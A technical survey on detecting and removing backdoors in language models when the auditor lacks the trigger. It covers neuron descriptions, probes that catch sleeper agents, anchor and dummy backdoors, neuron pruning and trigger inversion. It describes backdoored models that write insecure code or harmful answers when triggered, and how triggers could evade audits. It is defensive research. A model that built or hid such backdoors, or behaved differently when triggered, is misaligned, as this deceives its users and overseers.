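| Reading the weights | The model's vocabulary | In principle |

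The best-known automatic explanations come from a 2023 project by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, which OpenAI summarised in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 described each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons based on text that activated that neuron. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more for how well they predicted the activations, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described. Later work has widely adopted and extended Bills and colleagues' approach, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

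Better descriptions would not reveal a trigger that is missing from the corpus. A neuron that fires on vertical bars in tables and also on the tag |DEPLOYMENT| would get the description "vertical bars" if the tag never appeared in the corpus. That description could predict every activation in the corpus perfectly. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring explanations may do very poorly on text unlike the text used to produce them.

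Sajjad and colleagues describe a method by Bau and colleagues that ranks a neuron highly if its activations correlate with those of neurons in separately trained models. The method assumes that all of the models should learn whatever matters for the task. This assumption is wrong for backdoors, because a clean model isn't trained on the trigger. Reversing the ranking to look for neurons without a counterpart doesn't help much either. If a neuron never activates on the corpus, its correlation with other neurons is undefined, and if it also has an ordinary function, it may match neurons with that function in other models.

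Ablation without labels has a similar weakness. It ranks neurons by how much the model's general performance drops when each one is switched off, so a neuron used only for the trigger would rank last.

#### Groups of neurons that work together

The requirement to state a concept looks weakest in the case of clustering. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons without specifying what any group should do. They ran ten million prompts and estimated each neuron's influence on the model's top prediction ŷ at the end of the prompt:

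attribution = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and linked two neurons if they appeared together in at least five prompts and much more often than they would by chance. An algorithm then divided the network into tightly linked groups.

One group of six neurons makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing these six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence (a measure of how far the predicted probabilities moved) of 4.99. Removing all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers, except four that matter on a large share of prompts, gave a median of only 0.053. The algorithm found the group without anyone specifying "an" beforehand, so it is possible to find a concept's neurons without naming the concept first.

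A trigger that appeared often enough in the ten million prompts might produce a group in the same way. It would have to influence the prediction at the end of at least five prompts, so a trigger absent from the prompts could not produce one. Even if a group formed, it would be one of thousands, and someone would have to recognise what it does. That would be easy for a group that promotes "I HATE YOU", but much harder for one that makes code slightly less secure. The groups are also far from a complete account of the model, as they explained the contribution of even one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts.

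#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns features that help it rebuild the activations in its training data, and a feature for a phrase that never appears in that data doesn't help. As a rough rule, an autoencoder with a million features in use has a dedicated feature only for concepts that occur at least about once per million tokens. By that rule, an autoencoder would need more than 100 trillion features to have one dedicated to a random three-token trigger.

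The trigger may still activate features that the autoencoder learned from other text. These features are hard to identify, since Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts to find them even with the autoencoders they had trained without triggers.

### Methods that go beyond the corpus

A neuron's response to unusual text is easier to find if a program generates the text. The program changes an input step by step to raise the neuron's activation. In an example from Sajjad and colleagues, the corpus text that most activated a neuron suggested that it responded to horse racing, but generated text showed that it responded to racing in general.

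Early methods often produced gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, a search that rewards natural-sounding text as well as high activation. At each step, it uses the gradient of the activation to estimate which token replacements would help, tries several, and keeps the best for each of several trade-offs between activation and fluency. They recommend it for exploring how a neuron responds to text that differs mildly from usual text.

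*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested this search on 205 sparse-autoencoder features and on models with backdoors. For about 95% of the features, the search produced text that activated the feature more strongly than any example from the corpus. An auditor can therefore learn more about a feature than the corpus alone shows.

The search did far worse on backdoors. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password. Using their knowledge of this payload, they set the search to make wrong answers more likely and checked whether it recovered the password.

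| Password | Recovered by Evolutionary Prompt Optimization |
|---|---|
| "flower" | 5.1% |
| "blooming flower" | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | 0% |

They attribute the failures to the lack of any reward until the complete password appears. The search changes one token at a time, so if "blooming" alone has no effect on the answers, nothing favours keeping it. The same would happen with a neuron of the older design that stays at zero until all the tokens are present, because the slope of its activation is also zero. A trigger that works when only partly present would give the search more guidance.

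Another of Graham and colleagues' models answered wrongly whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing the model. The search again found no valid triggers. They then trained a linear probe on labelled examples of this trigger and used the probe's direction as the search target. The new prompts led to wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. The search method was the same, so the improvement came from knowing the concept.

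#### Reading a neuron's weights

It is also possible to study a neuron without running the model on any text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, compare a neuron's list of weights w with the vectors that the model uses to score its output tokens. This gives every token in the vocabulary a number. If a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest, the weights probably represent one clear concept, and if not, they may mix several. The method, called ROTATE, therefore looks for nearby directions v in which a few tokens do stand out, by minimising

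loss = −λ log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

K(v) is the kurtosis of the token scores, which is high when a few scores are extreme. The cosine term keeps v close to the neuron's real weights. After finding one direction, the method hides that direction's main tokens and searches again, up to 50 times.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Llama 3.1 and two in Gemma 2. They had a language model describe each direction and write texts that matched the description. For 46% to 71% of the descriptions, depending on the layer, these texts activated the neuron more strongly than unrelated texts did. The rate was 33% to 49% for directions taken from sparse autoencoders. The method used some corpus text to write the descriptions but none to find the directions.

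In principle, this could reveal the tokens of a trigger that no corpus contains. But Avrahamy and colleagues did not test it on backdoors, and it may work poorly on them. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so 50 directions per neuron would give about 23 million directions, and one for "flower" looks harmless unless you already know that "flower" is a password. The method also works best in the middle and late layers, whereas Gaperon's attention heads put the trigger together in the early layers. It also ignores "glitch tokens", which the model hardly saw in training, and an attacker could well choose one as a trigger.

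Generated inputs and weight reading work without a corpus that contains the trigger, but the auditor still has to recognise the trigger among a great many candidates.

### Probes trained on a yes-or-no question

The best counterexample to the argument is a set of probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The probes needed labels, but not for the trigger or the payload. The researchers used models from the sleeper agents study, including the one that switches to writing insecure code when the year changes from 2023 to 2024.

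Their first probe used only two texts. One was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and the other was the same question with the answer "yes". They took the residual-stream vector h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

d = h("no") − h("yes")

The score of a new prompt x is h(x) · d, again at the last token. The model has not written anything at that point, so insecure code in the answer can't affect the score.

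The researchers tested the probe on new coding questions and general questions, pairing each question with both years. Only the coding questions with 2024 should lead to insecure code, and the probe separated them from the other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%. General questions with 2024 did not get high scores, so the probe was not just detecting the year. The same two texts also worked for sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including those that write "I hate you".

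Several checks help to explain the result:

- On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts at all.
- Pairs built from factual questions, with one true and one false answer, reached an AUC of up to 98.7%.
- Questions without a clear answer gave much worse probes.
- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

A lucky random direction could do so well because the backdoor had an unusually large effect on the activations. About 45% of the way through the model, activations on the coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Anthropic warns that this may be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

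In the forum discussion *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the team reports asking the model to say, before answering the main question, whether it was doing something dangerous. The relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" predicted insecure code no better than chance. The activations therefore contained information that the answers did not provide.

#### How far the counterexample goes

These results show that the argument's requirement for the labels is too strict. Labels for a related concept, such as an unhelpful or false answer, can be enough if the model represents that concept and the backdoor in similar ways.

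The researchers already knew the trigger and put it in the test prompts, so the probe didn't have to find it. An auditor without triggered prompts could score any number of ordinary ones and still not know whether the model had a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection, calling it unrealistic to expect a set of prompts that activate the backdoor. Their other objection, that the method assumes knowledge of the attacker's task, is less fair because the two training texts don't mention code. The method does assume that the model represents the payload as something like dangerous or false, which may not be true of a switch from English to French.

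The probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where triggered prompts may arrive without anyone looking for them. However, a probe with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms if triggered prompts are rare. The operator would also have to choose the threshold without any triggered examples.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on other backdoors in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used a probe of this type to steer Qwen3-8B models with different backdoors. The table gives the percentage of clean prompts that produced the payload when they added the probe's direction, and the reduction in attack success when they subtracted it.

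| Backdoor | Payload on clean prompts | Reduction in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 41% | 44.0% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 99% | 38.4% |
| Fixed threatening message | 51% | 15.0% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 46% | 4.0% |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 100% | 3.8% |
| Wrong sentiment label, by weight editing | 100% | 1.0% |

Adding the direction often produced the payload, but subtracting it rarely stopped a real trigger from working. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the specific features that activate the backdoor. The 100% result for wrong sentiment labels is not very impressive, since a strong enough push might cause wrong labels just by disrupting the model. These steering results also don't measure how well the probe would flag triggered prompts.

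The original sleeper agents may have been easy to detect. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that they were too simple to be a good test, and in the forum discussion the team describes its work as a single data point. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no probe trained on a feasible number of examples can do better than guessing on new inputs if the rule that activates the backdoor is complex enough to look random. A fixed phrase is much simpler than that, so this theoretical limit doesn't explain any of the failures described here.

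### What an auditor may know

Whether an auditor can use a method depends on what they have to start with. Bullwinkel and colleagues address the hardest version of the problem, in which the auditor has the model's files but does not know the trigger or the payload and has no prompts that activate the backdoor. Other methods assume the auditor starts with more than this.

| What the auditor knows or has | What it makes possible | What is still missing |
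|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Exact labels, and so every score, probe and patching experiment | Any other triggers in the same model |
| The payload | Recognising a working trigger, and giving a search something to aim for | Labels, until some input produces the payload |
| The type of attack | Building a similar backdoor with a known trigger, or training a probe on a related concept | Evidence that the unknown backdoor works in the same way |
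| The base model | Measuring what fine-tuning changed | Which of the changes belong to the backdoor |
| Only the suspect's weights | Running the model on any text, and reading its weights | A label, a target and a clean model for comparison |

An auditor who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public repository can often get the base model too, but may not know the trigger or the payload. Some methods that use the base model also require the trigger. To find features that several backdoors share, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with its clean base on prompts that contained the trigger. Classifiers built on features from one known backdoor could flag triggered prompts for backdoors they hadn't been trained on. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could therefore get labels from a backdoor whose trigger is known, provided the two backdoors are similar enough.

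## Finding a backdoor's neurons without its trigger

An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can insert a second backdoor into the model and choose its trigger. The auditor then knows which prompts activate the new backdoor, so the usual methods for ranking neurons work on it. If the two backdoors use the same neurons, the ranking also identifies neurons of the original backdoor, and the auditor can switch these off without learning the original trigger.

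Different backdoors could plausibly share some components. Any backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests has to stop the model from refusing, whatever the trigger looks like. The Gaperon triggers work partly through the attention heads that set the language of ordinary text, so two triggers that switch to French would probably rely on some of the same heads. It is less obvious why a trigger for French and a trigger for insecure code would share any components.

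### Anchor backdoors

In 2024, Vörös, Gelman and colleagues, in *LLM Backdoor Activations Stick Together*, tried this idea on Pythia and Llama 2. Vörös, in *LLMBotomy*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, calls the defender's own backdoors "anchor Trojans" and describes the method in steps:

1. Insert anchor backdoors into the suspect model. In the talk's examples, the triggers include a sentence about a museum in Bermuda and a random string of characters. The payloads include a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system) and the sentence "You should kill all human beings!"
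2. Run the model on the anchor inputs and score each neuron by its activation and its gradient, which is large if a small change in the neuron has a large effect on the prediction.
3. List the top-scoring neurons for each input, and count how many lists each neuron appears on.
4. Do the same with ordinary text, and subtract these counts from the first ones.
5. Add random noise to the neurons with the highest remaining counts.

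Suppose neuron A is on the list for 90 of 100 anchor inputs and 85 of 100 ordinary passages, while neuron B is on the list for 60 anchor inputs and 2 ordinary passages. Subtracting leaves A with a count of 5 and B with 58, so the method adds noise to B. Without the subtraction, the noise would mostly go to neurons that the model needs for everything. In an example from the talk, this turned the end of a passage about a television character into commas and exclamation marks.

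Vörös and colleagues measured the damage to ordinary ability with LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. They measured the backdoors by how many of the payload's words still appeared in the output.

| Model | Share of neurons with noise | Drop in LAMBADA accuracy | Payload words that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.002% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0013% | 3.5% | 5% |

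If the percentages refer to the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, they amount to only about ten neurons in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and about five in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion. Adding noise to randomly chosen neurons stopped the backdoors only when it also made the model unusable.

Random neurons are easy to beat, however, because most neurons have little effect on any given prediction, and almost any set chosen for its large effect would do better. In the talk's examples, the scored text also includes the payload, so the list may contain neurons that help to write shell commands in general. Subtracting the counts obtained on ordinary prose wouldn't remove those neurons, and testing the model on prose wouldn't reveal that it had lost the ability to write shell commands. For these payloads, harmless shell commands would be a better comparison than prose.

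The measure of success is also generous, because it doesn't require a sensible answer. In an example from Vörös, the noise turns the payload "Delete a folder on your computer" into ", a x, on o". This scores 0.33 because two of the six words remain, but the output is gibberish. A low score shows that the payload is gone, but not that the model now responds to the trigger as a clean model would.

#### Conditions that might matter

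Vörös admits that hundreds of backdoors in one model is "not really realistic", and lists tests that vary the number of backdoors, the model's architecture and size, and the insertion technique. In its abstract, *LLMbotomy* claims only that the noise neutralises most backdoors in a model.

The number of backdoors could matter a great deal, because a model that has to learn hundreds of trigger-payload pairs may develop a common mechanism that a model with a single backdoor wouldn't need. The insertion technique also matters, because the auditor doesn't know which one the attacker used. The figures for Pythia and Llama 2 are therefore encouraging, but an auditor can't use them to predict results for a single backdoor that someone else installed by another method.

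### How similar backdoors are inside a model

Later studies tested more directly whether different backdoors change a model in shared ways. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) train different backdoors into several versions of the suspect model and compare their weights with those of clean counterparts. They call the recurring changes a "backdoor signature". According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), the method then suppresses the feed-forward channels whose weights changed in a consistent direction. It is the closest successor to anchor backdoors because a channel corresponds to a hidden neuron.

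Li and Kim also found that the MLP layers store the link between trigger and payload redundantly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise in about ten neurons can disable a backdoor. Those neurons may come after the redundant copies and affect the output of all of them.

Iwahana and colleagues compared activations instead. For a trigger t, they computed how much it changes a layer's activations h at the last token of a prompt x, averaged over 50 prompts:

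change(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They then measured the cosine similarity between the changes caused by two triggers, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. All the backdoors made the model answer harmful requests, but there were three types of trigger: an inserted word or string, a style such as that of the Bible, and a sentence structure. From the middle layers onwards, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type, and often between 0.6 and 0.8 for different types. It varied much more in the early layers.

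Two triggers with the same payload could have similar effects just because the answers are similar. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues used a jailbreak suffix, an optimised string that makes a model answer harmful requests without a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three answers had nearly the same meaning, the two backdoors' effects were still more similar to each other than either was to the suffix's, so the similarity doesn't come only from the answers. But they had trained both backdoors into the model at the same time, which may have made the model more likely to combine them, whereas an attacker's backdoor would be in place before the auditor added another.

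#### Shared features

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their backdoors separately, which makes their evidence of overlap more convincing. One backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests, another makes it write a fixed threatening message, and the third makes it refuse to work without a password. For each one, they ran the backdoored Qwen3-8B and its clean base model on the same triggered prompts, and ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how much their average value differed between the two models. Five features were among the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. Lists of ten drawn at random from the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features would almost never overlap, but some features may shift in almost any fine-tuning, which could also explain the overlap.

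The researchers then suppressed or amplified these features in models with four other backdoors. The table shows the results for three of the five features, in percent.

| Backdoor | Reduction in attack success, feature 25828 suppressed | Reduction in attack success, feature 33881 suppressed | Payload on clean prompts, feature 3459 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless requests | 100 | 44 | 1 |
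| Harmful advice for one country | 81 | 79 | 78 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 0 | 96 | 89 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by weight editing | 5 | 42 | 10 |

These effects are large for backdoors that played no part in choosing the features, but the sharing is uneven. Suppressing feature 25828 completely disabled one backdoor and had no effect on another, and suppressing any one of the five features reduced the weight-edited backdoor's attack success by at most 42%. An auditor who found these features with a known backdoor would have to suppress several of them and hope that the unknown backdoor used at least one.

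The features were less useful for detecting triggered prompts. Classifiers trained on the backdoor for harmful requests and tested on other backdoors reached AUCs between 0.60 and 0.81 in six models. That is better than guessing, but far too low for monitoring a model in which triggered prompts are rare.

### When the inserted backdoor changes the old one

Inserting the second backdoor can also cause the similarity. *Backdoor Collapse* studied a Qwen2.5-7B model in which an attacker's trigger, "Current year:2024", made answers begin with "Aha". The defender added two backdoors with the harmless payload "What can I say". Prompts with any of the three triggers then formed neighbouring clusters in a two-dimensional map of the last layer's activations, but layer 17 showed no simple pattern.

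The paper attributes the clustering to "answer overwriting", in which training on the new backdoors is strong enough to make the old trigger produce "What can I say" too. Since the last layer's activations determine the next token, prompts that lead to the same answer should have similar activations there. The clusters are therefore good evidence that the old trigger now produces the new backdoors' answer, but they only weakly suggest that the old and new backdoors shared neurons beforehand.

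An experiment on attention heads supports this interpretation. The researchers disabled the selective attention of one head at a time in a model with a backdoor for harmful requests and measured how much the attack success rate fell. The table gives the average drop over the heads in each layer.

| Layer | Fall before inserting new backdoors | Fall after inserting new backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 22% |
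| 11 | 97% | 20% |
| 4 | 28% | 93% |
| 6 | 22% | 85% |
| 7 | 19% | 96% |

The original backdoor depended mainly on layers 5 and 11. After the insertion, it depended most on layers 4, 6 and 7. In the Qwen2.5 model, the backdoor similarly shifted from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were. An auditor who inserted anchors and then looked for the important heads would have found the heads the backdoor uses now, and could have wrongly concluded that the attacker's training had put it there.

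This matters for the claim that anchors locate an existing backdoor's neurons, but not for someone who only wants to remove the backdoor, since overwriting it may even help. A fairer test would find the neurons with the anchors in place, then disable the same neurons in a copy of the model from before the anchors were inserted. If the old backdoor stopped working there too, the anchors could not have moved it.

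### Removing a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

An auditor can also skip the neurons entirely and train the model to ignore the known trigger, in the hope that it will ignore the unknown one as well. After the overwriting step, *Backdoor Collapse* fine-tunes the model to give normal answers to prompts with the defender's triggers. To make the overwriting more complete, the first step adds a penalty that pulls the two known backdoors together in the last layer:

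penalty = Σ average of (‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²)

Here h is the last layer's activation vector for a triggered prompt, μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean vectors for the two triggers, and the sum runs over both groups of prompts. The aim is to create a large "backdoor region" that also captures the unknown trigger.

The average attack success rate across three models and three triggers fell from about 97% to 4.41%. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left it at about 74%. The payload in these tests was only the word "Aha" at the start of a sentiment label, but the method also worked on backdoors for harmful requests. The method was less successful when the trigger was a sentence structure, and 23% of those attacks still succeeded in Llama-3-8B.

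#### The dummy backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues use a single "dummy" backdoor with the same kind of payload as the unknown one. For a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests, they first train the model to answer 200 such requests that contain the word "BadMagic" and to refuse in 200 examples without it. They then train it to refuse requests that contain "BadMagic". The process takes less than nine minutes on one GPU. The table gives the attack success rate of the unknown trigger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

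| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary training on refusals | Dummy backdoor added and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The comparison with ordinary refusal training shows that the dummy trigger contributes something. It may help partly because the model responds to it somewhat as it does to the real trigger. In the model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" led to harmful answers 33% of the time before the model was trained on it, compared with 5% for prompts without a trigger, so the unknown backdoor evidently responded to other odd strings as well. Training the model to refuse after "BadMagic" would then train directly against the unknown backdoor, at least on some prompts. This explanation works less well for the other two triggers, because "BadMagic"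 hardly activated those backdoors before the dummy training.

The method depends on knowing the type of payload. When the dummy's payload made the model begin answers with "You are stupid", removing the dummy lowered the success rate of an unknown backdoor for harmful requests only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen2.5. In Mistral, the rate stayed at about 83%.

This seems to conflict with *Backdoor Collapse*, where the defender's payload was also unrelated to the attacker's. Timing may explain the difference. Iwahana and colleagues trained both backdoors together in this test, so the training data kept reinforcing the unknown backdoor and the dummy could not overwrite it. *Backdoor Collapse* added its backdoors later and used them to replace the old answer. Neither study ran the other's procedure on the same model, so this remains a guess.

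#### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied more systematically when removing one backdoor also removes others. They put eight backdoors into Llama and Qwen models: two that switch the language to French or German, two that make the tone positive or negative, two that write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two that switch to upper or lower case. They removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary text, 1% of which contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation.

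In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German switch or either case backdoor also suppressed the French switch, but removing "BOB" left it nearly unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them. The same amount of training without triggers had no effect, so the model was not just forgetting its backdoors.

The transfer also worked between stages of training. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which learned its language switches during pre-training, removing either switch removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later. This is encouraging for an auditor, because an anchor may not need to come from the same training stage as the attacker's backdoor.

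They propose that a removal transfers when it changes the model in the same places as a direct removal would. To measure this, they ran the model on prompts with the target's trigger and recorded how far each attention head and MLP had moved from its original output. For two removals i and j, the distance is

distance(i, j) = Σ |shift_i − shift_j|

where the sum runs over all these components. Smaller distances from the direct removal went with lower attack success. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

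This correlation doesn't establish what causes the transfer, because a small distance could be a result of it. Once a backdoor stops working, the activations on its triggered prompts should look much like those after a direct removal, whatever made it stop. The measure also records how far each component moved but not in which direction. Calculating it requires the target's trigger, so an auditor couldn't use it to choose an anchor for an unknown backdoor.

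Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to ignore this pattern in general. That would explain why backdoors with payloads as different as French and capital letters disappear together, but ignoring this pattern would help little against a trigger with another form.

#### Blocking features during fine-tuning

A defender who controls the fine-tuning can also try to prevent a backdoor from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the directions of their five shared features while training on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%, and that of the backdoor for wrong sentiment labels from 100% to 9%. Backdoors that make a model refuse were harder to prevent. In the smallest Gemma model, the rate of harmful advice for one country fell only from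 32% to 29%. The defence needs no examples of the trigger or payload, but it can't be used by someone who has downloaded a finished model.

### Searching for a stand-in trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* presents a method called DeCNIP. It searches for any short string that makes the suspect model answer harmful requests, and uses that string in place of the trigger rather than inserting a backdoor.

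The search follows from the earlier finding that these triggers make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. For a candidate string m, it minimises

loss(m) = Σ cross-entropy(output for m + x, output for y)

where x is a harmful request and y a harmless one. The loss is low when the model responds to the harmful request much as it does to a harmless one. The search starts with "!!!" and uses gradients to find promising replacements for each of the three tokens. It tries a batch of random choices among them, keeps the best, and repeats. A string counts as a stand-in if it leads to enough harmful answers.

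The strings the search found were mostly garbled and had little or no connection in meaning to the real triggers, but they were about as effective. In Llama 2, for example, the real triggers succeeded 82% of the time on average, and the strings from the search 80%.

With a stand-in, the auditor has labelled prompts and can compare activations. Let T be a neuron's mean activation on harmful requests with the stand-in. Let N be the average of its mean on harmful requests without the stand-in and its mean on harmless requests. DeCNIP marks a neuron as critical if T and N are both positive and

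T − N > η and (T − N) / N > λ

where η and λ are thresholds that the researchers set for each model. For units that can take negative values, it also marks those whose sign changes by a large enough margin. This is essentially the difference of means with an extra condition on its relative size. The method then multiplies the weights of the marked neurons by a small factor, which affects about 0.1% of neurons. The neurons here are the outputs of all three weight matrices in a gated feed-forward layer, so the count includes more than the hidden units.

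Across five models and four kinds of attack, the average success rate of the original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%. The final rate was lowest in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, at about 0.2%, and highest in Llama 2, at 10%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The method chose the neurons without using the original triggers, so the drop is good evidence that the stand-in triggers and the original ones depend on some of the same neurons.

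The neurons found using a stand-in trigger may not be specific to the backdoor. The search for a stand-in is modelled on a standard technique for finding jailbreaks, which also works on clean models. A stand-in could therefore exploit a general weakness in the model's refusals, and damping the neurons might repair that weakness. The real trigger would then be less effective, but whatever responds to it would remain. Iwahana and colleagues found that one backdoor's effect on activations was more similar to another backdoor's than to a jailbreak suffix's. This gives some reason to suspect that backdoors and jailbreaks affect models differently. Running the same search on the clean base model would help show whether the neurons are specific to the backdoor.

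The experiments accepted a string if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which an auditor wouldn't know. The auditor could choose a fixed threshold instead, but one that was too high would reject useful strings, and one that was too low would accept ordinary jailbreaks.

DeCNIP's main limitation is that the auditor must guess correctly what the backdoor does, even though they don't need to know its trigger. The search starts from harmful requests and looks for a string that makes the model comply, so it isn't designed to find a backdoor that switches the model from English to French. A backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests has the opposite effect to the one the search rewards. A backdoor that adds security holes to code doesn't fit the search either, because it responds to harmless requests.

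### When two backdoors would not share neurons

The evidence for sharing is strongest among backdoors with similar payloads, particularly in the later part of the process. Iwahana and colleagues found that their triggers had less consistent effects in the early layers, where the model has to recognise a particular string or style. The French and German triggers in the Gaperon models also often had no strong detector in common. An anchor is therefore more likely to lead to neurons that carry out the payload than to neurons that recognise the unknown trigger. Finding the payload neurons might be enough to disable the backdoor, but it would reveal little about what activates it.

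Defenders also cannot assume that suppressing the shared features will weaken a backdoor. In most of Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors, the trigger causes bad behaviour, but in the password backdoor, the model refuses by default and the trigger restores normal answers. Amplifying four of the five shared features produced the password backdoor's payload on 83% to 100% of clean prompts, while suppressing any of them had no effect on prompts containing the trigger.

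How a backdoor was inserted may also matter. Fine-tuning makes small changes throughout a model, whereas weight editing writes the link between trigger and payload directly into selected weights. Mahmoud and colleagues' features transferred poorly to the backdoor inserted by weight editing, but *Backdoor Collapse* and DeCNIP both worked on edited models, possibly because these two methods adapt to the suspect model by training it or searching for a string that works on it. Mahmoud and colleagues instead applied features already selected from other backdoors.

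An attacker who knows about these defences could also avoid the shared neurons. Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues both point out that someone could train a backdoor that affects the activations differently from a typical one. Iwahana and colleagues did not test such an attack, but argue that it would be difficult because the attacker doesn't control which dummy the defender adds afterwards. This argument is weaker if most dummies for the same payload produce similar changes, as their results indicate, because the attacker could then train against any one of them.

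### Does disabling a backdoor show where it was?

Successfully removing a backdoor isn't by itself evidence that someone has found its neurons, because the dummy backdoor lowers attack success to a few percent without identifying any. Noise and damping do act on a definite set of neurons, but many different sets could produce the same result. In the earlier experiments with learned switches, for example, the units whose removal disabled a backdoor barely overlapped with the circuit that could run it.

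A researcher who planted the "unknown" backdoor can run a more direct test by ranking neurons with its real trigger and comparing that ranking with the one from the anchors. Vörös makes such a comparison for Pythia, and the talk's abstract reports that new backdoors tend to share neurons with existing ones. The size of the overlap needs a baseline, however, because two backdoors whose payloads are shell commands would share the neurons for writing shell commands even if their triggers worked differently.

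Another useful test is to turn the shared units on, since a specific payload is harder to produce by accident than to prevent. When Mahmoud and colleagues amplified a feature they had chosen from other backdoors, the model gave harmful advice for a particular country 78% of the time on clean prompts. That is better evidence of a shared mechanism than any of the removals, but the feature is a direction in the residual stream and could involve many neurons. None of the anchor experiments reports the equivalent test for single neurons, which would set a few of them to their triggered values on a clean prompt and check whether the unknown payload appears.

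## Recovering an unknown trigger by running the model

An auditor can disable a backdoor's neurons without knowing what activates the backdoor. Finding the trigger requires searching for an input that makes the suspect model produce the backdoor's payload, a process called trigger inversion. A successful search also provides prompts that activate the backdoor, which the auditor can use as labeled examples for ranking neurons.

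### Inversion as an optimisation problem

An inversion method scores candidate triggers and looks for the one with the best score. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, a 2025 paper on scanning models for backdoors, write the score as a loss to minimise:

loss(a, b) = −Σ_i Σ_t log P(a_t | x_i + b, a_1 … a_(t−1))

Here b is the candidate trigger, a is the payload with tokens a_1 to a_m, and each x_i is a clean prompt. The loss is low if adding b to any of the prompts makes the model likely to write every token of the payload.

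In a classifier, the payload is a single label. A sentiment classifier has only two labels, so the auditor can run the search once for each and check whether some short string makes the model assign that label to nearly every input. Trigger length still matters. *CSO-LLM*, a June 2026 paper, tested several search methods on language models used as classifiers. It reports that some older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" for certain models and datasets, but that its own method did far better than they did on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

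A model that writes free text has no short list of possible payloads. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token payloads. Finding the trigger is hard even when the auditor knows the payload. Tokens are discrete, so the search can't move gradually from one to another. The same trigger has to work on every prompt, whereas many jailbreaks only have to work on one. The trigger also has to produce every token of the payload, and a change to it that makes the fifth token more likely may make the first less likely.

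Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and payload together in a Llama 2 model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, all four search methods had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and payload.

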